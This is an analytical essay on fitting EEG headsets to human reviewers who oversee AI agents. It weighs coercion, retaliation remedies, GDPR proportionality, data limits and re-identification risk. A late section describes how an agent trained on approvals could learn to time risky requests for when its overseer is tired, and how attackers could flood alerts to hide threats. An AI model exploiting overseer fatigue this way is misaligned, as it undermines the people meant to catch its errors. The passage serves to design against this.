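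Bagenstos (2020), in *Consent, Coercion, and Employment Law*, explains why this reasoning is unsatisfactory. Legal rules help determine each side's bargaining power, so a judge who takes those rules as the baseline has already settled much of the question of coercion. He also finds the US Supreme Court inconsistent. Workers could have avoided either an arbitration agreement or a compulsory union fee by finding another job, but the Court treated the fee as coercion and the agreement as a free choice, even though workers had to sign the agreement to keep their jobs.

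Under AB 1883, an employer that gives this ultimatum in Los Angeles from January will probably be demanding something illegal, while one in Las Vegas may be within its rights. It would be odd to conclude that only the reviewer in Los Angeles is being coerced.

A bonus for wearing a monitoring headset can become a penalty if basic pay falls behind what other employers offer. *Payment in challenge studies*, which concerns research where volunteers agree to be infected with a disease, argues that payment can hardly coerce anyone, because it adds an option and leaves people free to decline. That seems right when the bonus comes on top of the going rate. But suppose a company pays reviewers $4,000 a month plus $200 for wearing a headset, then freezes basic pay while comparable employers raise theirs to $4,200. Reviewers who wear headsets now earn the going rate, and those who don't earn $200 less,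 although nothing on their payslips has changed.

The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that an offer can coerce when the person making it keeps the recipient from a better alternative. *Coercive Wage Offers* reports the objection that this would make nearly every wage offer coercive, since an employer could always hand over more of its wealth. A narrower version avoids the problem by comparing the offer with what the company would have paid if it had never introduced headsets. That amount may be hard to prove, but pay records from before the scheme would help.

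A safety certificate could put pressure on reviewers to accept monitoring without any single employer threatening them. An industry body might certify only reviewers who have worn a fatigue sensor for 100 hours, and companies might let only certified reviewers approve irreversible actions. Wertheimer would ask whether the requirement is legitimate before calling it coercive. Others would call it coercive even if it is legitimate, but possibly justified, as when a police officer orders an armed man to drop his gun. This disagreement is mostly about words, since both sides still have to ask whether the sensor prevents enough harm.

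The certificate would, however, take away the option of working elsewhere. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that each worker can be free to leave the working class even though they cannot all leave it together. In the same way, a few uncertified posts would let any one reviewer avoid the sensor, but there would not be enough of them for every reviewer to do so.

### How a voluntary pilot becomes compulsory

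A voluntary scheme can become compulsory without anyone planning it. Suppose the company invites four of its twenty reviewers to try headsets for six weeks and promises to use the scores only to schedule breaks. The pilot goes well, so the company offers a reward to anyone who joins. Tan Le, chief executive of the headset maker Emotiv, suggests that workers might opt in for such a reward, through wellness programmes that give discounts on medical insurance (*Are You Ready for Workplace Brain Scanning?*, IEEE Spectrum, 2022, reproduced by Employment Law Information Network).

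Suppose a company lets the twenty people who review its AI agent's work choose whether to wear headsets that score their attention, and seventeen agree. People who expect good scores have the least reason to refuse, so a supervisor may assume that the other three expect bad ones. One of them may have epilepsy that she doesn't want to disclose, and another may dislike the idea, but both now have a reason to join. Once everyone has joined, the company can require headsets in new contracts as normal practice. If the agent later deletes the wrong accounts, a manager can use the scores to check who was paying attention.

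Some researchers expect employers to move in this direction. The neuroethicist James Giordano told IEEE Spectrum that companies would standardise such measurements, which "very quickly become comparative". Piedmont Exedra's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*, a CalMatters report from August 2026, quotes Alexander Kies, a researcher at RWTH Aachen University. He thinks employers will start by monitoring fatigue and later use brain data in management decisions, until workers can no longer tell whether the monitoring protects or controls them.

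These are predictions, and a company could stop at any step. The documented cases show single steps and not the whole sequence.

### Headbands in mines and caps in factories

| Product or employer | Reported use | Main source of the claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartCap | EEG headbands for miners and lorry drivers | Vendor and a mining trade association | On sale, with documented use in mines |
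| State Grid Zhejiang | Brain sensors in caps since 2014 | A company official, 2018 | Not independently confirmed |
| Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric | Caps on production lines | The company, 2018 | Not independently confirmed |
| Deayea | Devices for high-speed train drivers | The vendor, 2018 | Not independently confirmed |
| Emotiv | Trials with SAP, Dell and JLL | The vendor, and JLL for its own trials | Described as experiments |
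| InnerEye | EEG for airport X-ray screening | The vendor, 2022 | Pilots in 2022 |

The best evidence of routine use is for SmartCap, the fatigue headband that California's legislators discussed. The National Mining Association, an American trade group, describes a project that monitored 20 to 25 open-pit operators per shift. A screen in the truck's cab showed a new reading every two or three minutes, and an alert warned drivers whose fatigue was high. Wenco, a mining technology company in the Hitachi group, bought the product in May 2021, according to Mining Magazine's *SmartCap*.

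Best Practice AI, which collects examples of AI in business, reports that Rio Tinto required truck drivers with high readings to discuss a fatigue plan with their supervisors. The account also lists Newcrest Mining, which another company took over in 2023, as a user, so it probably describes earlier practice and may not reflect what Rio Tinto does now. A driver who has to explain his readings to a supervisor is no longer wearing the headband only for his own benefit, although a conversation about fatigue is not necessarily a penalty, and a sleepy driver in a haul truck could kill someone.

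Claims about how well the headband works come mostly from its seller. Wenco says customers saw safety improve immediately, and that businesses can identify which team members need "additional support". "Additional support" might mean extra rest or the start of a disciplinary file. Geotab's product listing, *SmartCap*, says that head turns and behaviour do not affect EEG, which is hard to believe because muscle movements easily disturb the signal.

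The reports from China describe more intrusive monitoring, on weaker evidence. *'Forget the Facebook leak'* (Chen 2018), a South China Morning Post article, reported that workers at Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric wore caps that monitored their brainwaves, and that managers used the data to adjust the pace of production. The report relied on the company's own account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Feeling Down?* says the company required workers to wear the devices, but it retells the same report and so adds little evidence.

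An official at State Grid Zhejiang, a power company with about 40,000 employees, claimed that profits had risen by $315 million since it introduced brain-monitoring caps in 2014. The figure, repeated in the World Economic Forum's *These Chinese workers' brain waves are being monitored* (2018), comes to almost $7,900 per employee. It doesn't show how much of the increase, if any, came from the caps, because an electricity company's profits can rise for many other reasons. MIT Technology Review's *With brain-scanning hats, China signals it has no interest in workers' privacy* expressed doubt that the caps could detect emotions at all.

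More than eight years later, the evidence does not seem much better. The article in Piedmont Exedra still uses "reportedly" in describing how a Chinese power company sends workers home or removes them from critical posts after a warning. If the report is true, even caps that don't work could be coercive, because a worker can lose a post over a meaningless reading.

Emotiv's office trials were more limited. SAP used the company's technology to personalise training, Dell to schedule breaks and the property company JLL to study office layouts. Emotiv says that its earbuds show individual results only to the wearer, that managers receive group figures, and that the system withholds those figures when a group is too small for anonymity. These are good protections if they work as described, but they would not protect a reviewer whose manager asked to see the results on her phone.

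### Whether to legislate before the harm

Isaac Bryan, who wrote AB 1883, told CalMatters that he wanted to prevent predictable problems at work: "You'd rather not have horror stories." Sara Flocks of the California Labor Federation compared brain monitoring to the Industrial Revolution, when attempts to get more work out of employees led to poor conditions. Senator Jerry McNerney, who co-wrote an earlier bill on automated decisions at work, wanted to protect workers while letting employers explore the technology. Legislators removed neural data from that bill to win votes, but the governor vetoed it.

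The companies also say they oppose abuse. Kim Old of Emotiv told CalMatters that neural data should not be used for "covert or coercive workplace surveillance". But a seller cannot easily control what a customer's managers say to staff who decline monitoring, so such statements are a poor substitute for a rule that binds employers.

The strongest argument for waiting to regulate is that brain data still reveals less about workers than other data does, as even Farahany, who supports regulation, told CalMatters. But waiting can make monitoring harder to refuse, because it is much easier to turn down a pilot than a headset that the whole industry already uses.

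### Doubt, performance and blame

InnerEye's airport system is the documented product closest to the work of an AI overseer. A trained screener watches about three X-ray images per second, and software uses EEG to detect the brain's response to a weapon. The company says two experts can cover 15 scanners while an AI system learns from their responses. The company also claims to detect hesitation. "We know when they aren't sure," its founder, Amir Geva, told IEEE Spectrum.

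InnerEye uses screeners' uncertainty to train its AI, which is a sensible purpose, and there is no report of an airport using it against a screener. But an employer that could count each person's moments of doubt could also rank people by them. Overseers might respond by avoiding difficult cases, which most need an experienced person, though this is only an inference.

The worry that overseers will perform for the sensor has slightly more support. *The challenge of wearable neurodevices for workplace monitoring* raises the concern, though not as a finding, that workers may force smiles or hide their emotions "to please the algorithm". Emotion software in call centres already prompts staff to change their tone, so some employers do reward a performance. A reviewer whose webcam score fell whenever she looked away would learn to stare at the screen, even when she needed to look away to think.

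Monitoring could also cause some of the fatigue that the employer wants to detect. FEES's *Smart Digital Systems for All*, a statement from European ergonomists, lists excessive monitoring among the causes of stress, overload and mental fatigue in digital workplaces. The statement is expert opinion about digital systems in general, and nobody has shown that it applies to overseers who wear headsets.

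The clearest danger is that reviewers will be wrongly blamed for inattention, although this is an inference, because no published case involves an AI overseer. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong accounts, and an investigator checks the attention scores from the reviewer's headset for the ten minutes before she approved the deletion. If the headset wrongly flags 10% of attentive minutes as inattentive, and the errors are independent, a reviewer who was attentive throughout would have a 65% chance of at least one low score. The chance would be lower if false alarms clustered, but an investigator looking for an explanation would still often find a low score to blame.

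A high score might not protect her either, because the company could argue that she was alert and must have seen the problem. Whether high or low, the score would draw attention away from the people who built the agent, set the size of the queue or decided that one person could approve the deletion of 4,000 accounts.

### Remedies against retaliation

The most direct remedy for coercion is to offer equal posts without monitoring, so that a reviewer who refuses it loses nothing. In a team of twenty, however, everyone would know who had refused. An employer could reduce this problem by making unmonitored work the default and letting people ask for a headset, so that nobody has to refuse one.

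A ban on retaliation would protect reviewers whose employers offer no such choice. American law already forbids most private employers from punishing someone who refuses a lie detector test, so a similar rule for neural monitoring would not be radical. Retaliation would be hard to prove, though, because an at-will employer need not give any reason for a dismissal, and Bagenstos argues that the at-will rule weakens workplace protections in general. Legislators could presume retaliation if an employer disciplined or demoted a reviewer within, say, six months of her refusal, and require the employer to show that it would have done the same anyway. This might occasionally protect a careless reviewer, but an employer with good records of her mistakes could rebut the presumption. The ban should also cover hiring, or companies could select applicants who agree to headsets.

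Collective bargaining deals better with the pressure that builds as more people join, because the reviewers decide together before anyone stands out for refusing. It also helps offset the employer's greater power. The Economic Policy Institute's *The powerful role of unproven economic assumptions in work law* criticises the assumption that an employee's right to quit roughly balances the employer's power to dismiss. But Bagenstos cites a 2016 estimate that only about one in twenty American private-sector workers belonged to a union, so most reviewers there could not rely on collective bargaining. A union could also accept headsets in exchange for a pay rise that most members wanted, so the reviewer with epilepsy would still need an individual right to refuse.

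An independent appeal matters most after a headset score has harmed a reviewer. The person who hears it should be outside her chain of management, know how often the headset is wrong, and have the power to reverse the decision. That person should also judge her approval by what was on her screen when she gave it. Even a fair appeal could force her to reveal a diagnosis or medication to explain an unusual reading, so it would be better to keep the scores out of discipline altogether and use appeals to catch managers who break that rule.

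## Necessity and limits on collecting, keeping and using the data

A ban on retaliation would let a reviewer refuse a headset safely. It would not settle whether her employer has a good enough reason to use one, or what should happen to the recordings if she agrees. European courts and regulators usually approach such questions with a proportionality test. Applied to the headsets, the employer would have to show that:

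1. it has a legitimate aim, such as preventing harmful approvals;
2. the headsets help to achieve that aim;
3. no less intrusive measure would achieve it as well;
4. the benefit is large enough to justify the intrusion on reviewers.

The GDPR's preamble includes a version of the third condition, that organisations should process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. The word "reasonably" allows some consideration of cost. A second person checking every approval would probably catch more errors than a headset, but would double the work. An employer can fairly object to that, though a small saving is a poor reason to record someone's brain activity.

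### Applying the test to each purpose

A fitness-for-duty check needs only a short recording, but it might not work well enough. Suppose one of the twenty reviewers arrives unfit to work on a typical day, and a headset correctly classifies 90% of fit people and 90% of unfit people. It would usually catch the unfit reviewer, but it would also turn away about two of the other nineteen. A reaction-time test would make mistakes too, but it measures something closer to the job and leaves no brain recording, so the company should try that first. A hospital could justify a headset for the radiologist who audits an AI tool's diagnoses only if the headset caught dangerous fatigue that the simpler test missed.

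Using the data to adapt the workload is easier to justify in one respect, because a false alarm does little harm if it only brings a break forward. But the headset has to record all day, and the employer would have to show that adapting the workload this way worked better than regular breaks and a cap on the queue. That seems unlikely for someone overseeing refunds, but more plausible for someone who supervises dangerous machinery alone at night.

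In ordinary work, treating a brain response as a judgement about the AI probably fails the third and fourth conditions, because an undo button or a short delay would catch many of the same slips with much less intrusion. Developers who want to train an agent on such responses could recruit paid volunteers for a separate study.

Ranking and discipline also have a legitimate aim, since an employer may assess how well people work, but they fail every other condition. Attention scores are a poor measure of this, because a reviewer with low scores may catch every bad refund. Workload scores are no better. Schneegass, Dritsa and colleagues (2026) point out in *The CHI26 Workshop on the Future of Cognitive Personal Informatics* that workload has no baseline, and that the task determines whether a high or low level is desirable. Two people can react equally fast with different amounts of mental effort,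 so a ranking could penalise the one who has to try harder. According to Smedley (2025), UNESCO's Recommendation warns against workplace uses that monitor productivity or profile employees.

### What an employer could do instead

| Method | What it can catch or prevent | What it misses | What the employer learns about a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG headset | Some drowsiness and strain | Too much trust in the agent | Signs of fatigue, and possibly of illness or doubt |
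| Shorter shifts | Fatigue from long periods of work | Tiredness she brings from home | Nothing |
| Planted test errors | Poor checking, whatever the cause | The moment her attention lapses | How many planted errors she catches |
| Second reviewers | Errors that one person overlooks | Errors that fool both people | How often colleagues disagree with her |
| Interaction logs | Approvals of cases she never opened | Careless reading of a case she did open | What she clicked and when |
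| Workload estimates from the environment | Periods that would strain most people | Differences between people | Very little |

Planted errors come closest to measuring what the employer needs to know. The company inserts a fake request that breaks a rule, such as a refund for an order that never existed, and if a reviewer approves the request, the software cancels it. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of bags. With five fakes a shift, the company would have 100 results for each reviewer after 20 shifts. If a reviewer caught 80 of them, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to rank colleagues who score 78% and 83%.

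Unlike a headset, planted errors would reveal when a well-rested reviewer trusts the agent too much. They might also make people more careful for a while, as a visible failure seemed to do in the programming experiment. The employer should tell reviewers that it plants errors. It should also count the good requests they wrongly reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

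People tend to find the same cases difficult, so a second reviewer catches fewer of the first one's misses than if their misses were unrelated. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of bad actions. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 4%. If all the misses come from the harder half of the cases but are otherwise unrelated, each reviewer misses 40% of that half, and both miss 16% of it, or 8% of all bad actions. The second reviewer should therefore decide before seeing the first one's answer, and ideally before seeing the agent's recommendation.

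The company can keep the cost down by using second reviewers only for irreversible actions. If the team handles 8,000 requests a day and 2% of them are irreversible, a two-minute second check of each would take a little over five hours, less than one extra shift.

Interaction logs take the least extra effort to collect, since the company already needs a record of who approved what. But a log of every keystroke could still reveal a great deal about a reviewer, while a list of the documents she opened would usually be enough to show whether she had looked at a case.

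Nobody appears to have compared these methods with a headset among people who oversee AI. Without that comparison, an employer can't show that it meets the third condition. Trying the alternatives first would make sense, because testing shorter shifts produces no brain recordings, even if the shifts don't help.

### Estimating workload on a submarine

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a way to estimate an overseer's workload without sensors on the body. Their example is a submarine's fire control technician, who operates the combat control system and, in the proposal, also watches a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand nodes. An AI system investigates unusual events on the network and writes out its reasoning for the technician to review. The submarine already records what is happening around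 it, so software could apply rules such as these:

- More than 15 tracked contacts, such as nearby vessels, means high load, and 5 to 15 means medium load.
- Three or more manoeuvres in the past hour mean high load.
- A powered weapon or a person overboard means high load.
- Active training displays mean low load.

The result is an estimate of load for the whole room, and the software treats higher load as a sign that the technician can review less. It separately estimates how exposed the submarine is to a cyberattack through its communications. The software holds back more low-value alerts when load is high and passes on more alerts when exposure is high. It can handle an alert automatically, prompt the technician to check one step of the AI's reasoning, or request a full audit. If communications allow, it can also send the case to experts on shore.

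The central claim, that these data predict when people review badly, is untested. Conklin and colleagues call it "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result" and say that the rules still need calibration. The idea is still useful for an office. The refund company could count open cases, urgent requests and hours since the last break, then slow the queue for the whole team when the total got too high. This system would not detect that a reviewer had slept for only three hours, but it would also keep that information from her employer.

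Conklin and colleagues say their method needs nothing that requires consent. That conclusion seems too hasty for a workplace. Horiuchi's source-neutral test arguably covers the method's estimate, because it appears on the submarine's display as "Operator Cognitive Load" and a duty roster would show who the operator was. The intrusion is small, though, because the estimate would be the same for anyone on duty.

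Hiding alerts from a busy technician could also hide a real attack. The proposal therefore requires the system to save all automatically handled alerts for later audit and to make the technician regularly review a sample. An employer that slowed or filtered a reviewer's queue would need similar checks.

### Impact assessments and the OECD's findings

Article 35 of the EU's GDPR requires employers to complete a written data protection impact assessment before they start any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. They must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and explain how they will reduce them. Where appropriate, they must also ask the people affected, or their representatives, for their views. If the risk would remain high despite these measures, they must consult the data protection authority before they start.

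The headsets would almost certainly require an assessment. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines list nine warning signs and say that two are usually enough to require one. At least four would apply here, because the employer would be scoring people, monitoring them systematically, using new technology, and doing this to employees, whom the guidelines treat as vulnerable. A useful assessment would report how often the headset was wrong about the company's own reviewers and what happened when the company tried longer breaks. The system's weakness is that the employer writes the assessment itself and generally does not have to publish it.

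The employer would also depend on information from the headset's manufacturer. In October 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a paper on governing neurodata. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the paper draws on a study of 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. The companies generally classify their data as physiological, non-physiological, inferred, or ancillary (such as device metadata). An attention score would be inferred data, which the industry already treats as distinct from the signal.

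Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, highlighted another of the paper's findings, that the companies had dealt with medical-device regulators but almost none reported any contact with data-protection authorities. Sixteen companies are a small sample, and some may make medical products that need a device regulator's approval. Still, an employer should not assume that a headset on the market has been through a privacy review. The OECD also recommends clearer rules on who is responsible for neurodata and how to classify it. Britain's data-protection regulator aims to consult on its own neurodata guidance in early 2027.

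### Limits on the data and the harms they prevent

Even if a headset passes the proportionality test, the employer should limit what it collects and what happens to it afterwards.

| Limit | What it means for the headsets | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Minimisation | They record only the signals and hours needed to detect drowsiness | Software finds signs of illness in data that nobody needed |
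| Processing on the device | Each headset calculates its own warnings and sends no EEG | The employer, the vendor or a thief obtains the recordings |
| Short retention | The headset overwrites the signal within seconds | Better software extracts more from old recordings |
| Purpose limitation | The queue software cannot pass readings to the personnel department | A reading that once earned her a break lowers her annual rating |
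| Access control | Only the reviewer sees her warnings | A supervisor looks at them out of curiosity or suspicion |
| Deletion | The company and its vendor erase every copy, including backups | Her data outlasts her consent or her job |
| No discipline or AI training without separate authority | Agreeing to one use never permits these two | Her own recordings cost her the job or help to build a product |

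The GDPR's rule of data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Horiuchi would impose duties earlier, when an organisation designs a system to infer mental states, before the system has produced a score. Keeping a score or passing it on would renew those duties. This would discourage employers from assuming that an old file is harmless because nobody objected when it was new.

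Processing data on the device protects reviewers only if the data stays there. Many headsets need calibration, and a vendor may want to collect the calibration recordings to improve its software. Before buying a headset, the employer should find out whether calibration takes place on the device.

Purpose limitation under the GDPR still allows data to be reused for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the relationship between the person and the organisation, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences of reuse and any safeguards. Almost all of these factors would weigh against using queue-management scores in annual reviews. But an employer could try to avoid the compatibility test by naming both purposes at the start. The proportionality test then becomes essential, because announcing a purpose in advance doesn't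 justify it.

Access control needs both technical and organisational measures. In *The marriage of neurotechnologies and AI*, Chiurco, Favaro and colleagues (2026) suggest encrypting data and not storing all of it in one place. That would make a theft less damaging, but encryption would not stop a manager who has the key from reading the data.

Discipline and AI training deserve their own rule because employers have strong reasons to use neural data for both. Mindwise's *Brain Data Leak Out* relays reports that Chinese train drivers must wear EEG headbands and can be disciplined or dismissed if they seem unfocused, though its sources date from 2018 and 2020. An employer should need separate authority from a specific law to use the data for discipline, since workers can rarely refuse their employer freely. For AI training, that authority could come from an agreement that workers can decline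 without penalty.

In September 2026, a European ethics advisory group raised the issue of neurodata being reused in AI models and called for governance to cover more than individual devices, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026). That makes sense for training, because one model can be trained on data from many headsets. The employer's contract should forbid the vendor from using reviewers' recordings to improve its products. Under the GDPR, a vendor that decides to do so anyway becomes legally responsible for that use.

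The case for limiting only the use of neural data is weaker for employers than for laboratories, because employers do not control every later use. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues that use-based laws protect basic research without freezing science. This is a good argument for laboratories, which often can't know in advance what a dataset will show. But according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), a report by the UN Secretary-General warns that state authorities may gain access to neural data from consumer devices, or that the data may become evidence in court. The refund company could keep all its promises and still receive a court order for its files, but it could not hand over recordings it had already routinely deleted.

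### Why removing names is not enough

Software may still be able to identify people after an employer removes their names from the recordings it keeps. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026) tested this in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, using two public datasets of 9 and 54 people who imagined moving parts of their bodies. The software learned from each person's first session, then tried to identify them from short recordings of the second. The best method for short recordings was right 90.8% of the time in both groups, compared with 11% and 2% for guessing. Another method, which pooled many recordings from one session, was right every time in the smaller group and 90.7% of the time in the larger one.

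The group of twenty reviewers is between these two in size, and their employer would have recordings of all of them, labeled with their names, from calibration. Office recordings would be noisier, but an eight-hour shift would provide far more data to pool. Removing names would therefore do little to prevent the employer from identifying a reviewer.

Disguising the signal only partly prevents re-identification. Muhaimin and Nagarajan designed a transformation to counter five attacks, and it cut the success rate of the best one to 15.6% in the smaller group and 9.9% in the larger. A different kind of software still identified 83.3% of the disguised recordings in the smaller group and 38.1% in the larger. In *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025) substantially reduced re-identification while keeping EEG useful for detecting sleep stages. An employer that knows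 it needs only one result can instead store that result and delete the signal.

Outsiders would find identification harder, because they need a named recording for comparison. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, stress that telling two people's data apart is different from knowing who those people are. They cite a study that tried to match brain scans, with the faces removed, to photographs. It succeeded 9.6% of the time with 157 possible matches and 0.8% of the time with 6,500. Their panel judged that between 38% and 67% of 34 types of brain-imaging data could be shared with few restrictions, given suitable safeguards. These findings are a good reason not to exaggerate the risk from published research data, but they offer little reassurance to an employee whose employer holds the key linking recordings to names.

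Replacing EEG with heart recordings would not prevent re-identification. In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Rahmani (2025) used recordings of the heart's electrical activity to re-identify people with 85% accuracy in data from 109 participants. The software also wrongly matched about 16% of strangers to people in its reference data, so someone could be blamed for another person's recording.

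### The athletes' headbands

A dispute over athletes' brain data shows how hard it can be to check whether a company deletes EEG. In September 2025, Hunterbrook's *BrainCo* investigated the company BrainCo, a headband maker founded in the United States and now based in China. Riccardo Ceccarelli, a sports doctor who trains athletes with the headbands, said their brain data was saved in the cloud. His clients include the tennis player Jannik Sinner and the racing driver Charles Leclerc. BrainCo said its app erased EEG after each use, and according to the headband's privacy policy, only scores went to the company's servers. But another BrainCo policy listed raw EEG among the data the company collected.

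Hunterbrook did not show that anyone had stolen or published the athletes' recordings, or that the Chinese government had obtained them. Some headlines still called this a leak, and Mindwise also uses the word while leaving open whether the allegations are true. Hunterbrook's stronger evidence concerns BrainCo's contradictory statements and the Chinese laws under which authorities could demand data. It also quotes developer documents that describe the device sending out brain data every half second, but this may only mean that an app on the user's phone receives it. A former employee doubted that the devices could collect much data.

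An employer should therefore not rely on a vendor's privacy policy. It could ask an independent engineer to check what the headset transmits, and include in the contract a right to repeat the check, since a software update could change what the headset sends.

### Keeping the overseer's state from the AI

The agent should never receive information about how tired or attentive its overseer is, because it could then send its riskiest requests when she was least likely to stop them. Training could produce this behaviour without any deliberate plan by the agent. Suppose developers reward an agent whenever a person approves its requests, and tired reviewers approve 95% of them while alert ones approve 85%. If the agent can tell when a reviewer is tired, training will tend to favour asking then.

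It is reasonable to argue for telling an agent when its overseer is struggling, since the agent might then wait or explain itself more simply. But a separate scheduling program could hold back the agent's request or shorten its explanation without telling it why. In the submarine proposal, for instance, a component outside the agent decides how much of the AI's reasoning to show when load is high.

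Fully separating the agent from the monitoring data is difficult. If the scheduler slows the queue whenever a reviewer seems drowsy, the agent may be able to tell that she is drowsy from how long its requests wait. The company could hide this by returning decisions at fixed times. It should also keep reviewers' scores out of the agent's training data, although the agent might still learn from ordinary approval records that people are less careful late in a shift.

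Attackers could exploit the same information or try to change it. Conklin and colleagues leave out some measures, such as how quickly the display changes, partly because an attacker might influence them. But the system they describe uses the volume of alerts as an input, and an attacker could surely increase that volume. A flood of trivial alerts might make the technician look overloaded, and the system would then hide more of what it classified as unimportant.

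### What 57.6 million values would show

A headset with eight channels, each sampled 250 times a second, would produce 57.6 million values in a reviewer's eight-hour shift (8 channels × 250 samples per second × 28,800 seconds). Her employer could keep all of these values or far fewer.

| What the employer keeps | Values per shift | What they still reveal | What an accident investigator would lose |
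|---|---|---|---|
| Raw EEG | 57.6 million | Her identity, possible signs of illness, and perhaps her reactions to particular requests | Nothing |
| One attention score a minute | 480 | How her attention seemed to rise and fall | The means to recalculate a score or check for a loose sensor |
| Drowsiness alerts | A few | When the software classed her as drowsy | Her scores before an alert, and proof that the headset was working when there was none |
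| Nothing, because only she sees the alerts | 0 | At most, that she took a break | All sensor evidence about her state |

Keeping scores instead of the raw signal reduces the number of values 120,000-fold, but it does not reduce the risk to her privacy in proportion. She would accumulate 105,600 scores over 220 shifts a year. A regular dip in the afternoon might show when her medication wears off, and a decline over several months might suggest an illness she has told nobody about. Even a few alerts can be revealing if she gets ten a week and her colleagues each get one.

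Without the EEG data, an investigator would lose less than the table might suggest. If the agent deletes 4,000 accounts by mistake, the investigator needs to know what the agent requested, what the reviewer saw, how long she had been working and how many cases were waiting. Ordinary logs can record all of this. EEG might also indicate that she was half asleep, but a low score is weak evidence when most alarms are false.

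Deleting the raw signal could also harm the reviewer, who might need it to prove that a loose sensor caused a low score. If the employer keeps alerts, it should record the signal quality with each one. She would have much less to disprove if the employer kept no alerts.

A possible compromise is a sealed recording, similar to a cockpit voice recorder. The headset would continually overwrite its memory, keeping only the last ten minutes, or 1.2 million values, encrypted. An independent investigator could unlock the recording after a serious accident. This might be worth considering for someone who supervises a surgical robot, where people usually notice an accident at once. It would be almost useless for refunds, because the company might not discover a fraud until weeks after the headset had overwritten the recording. The refund company would do better to keep a good approval log and give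 private drowsiness alerts to reviewers who want them.
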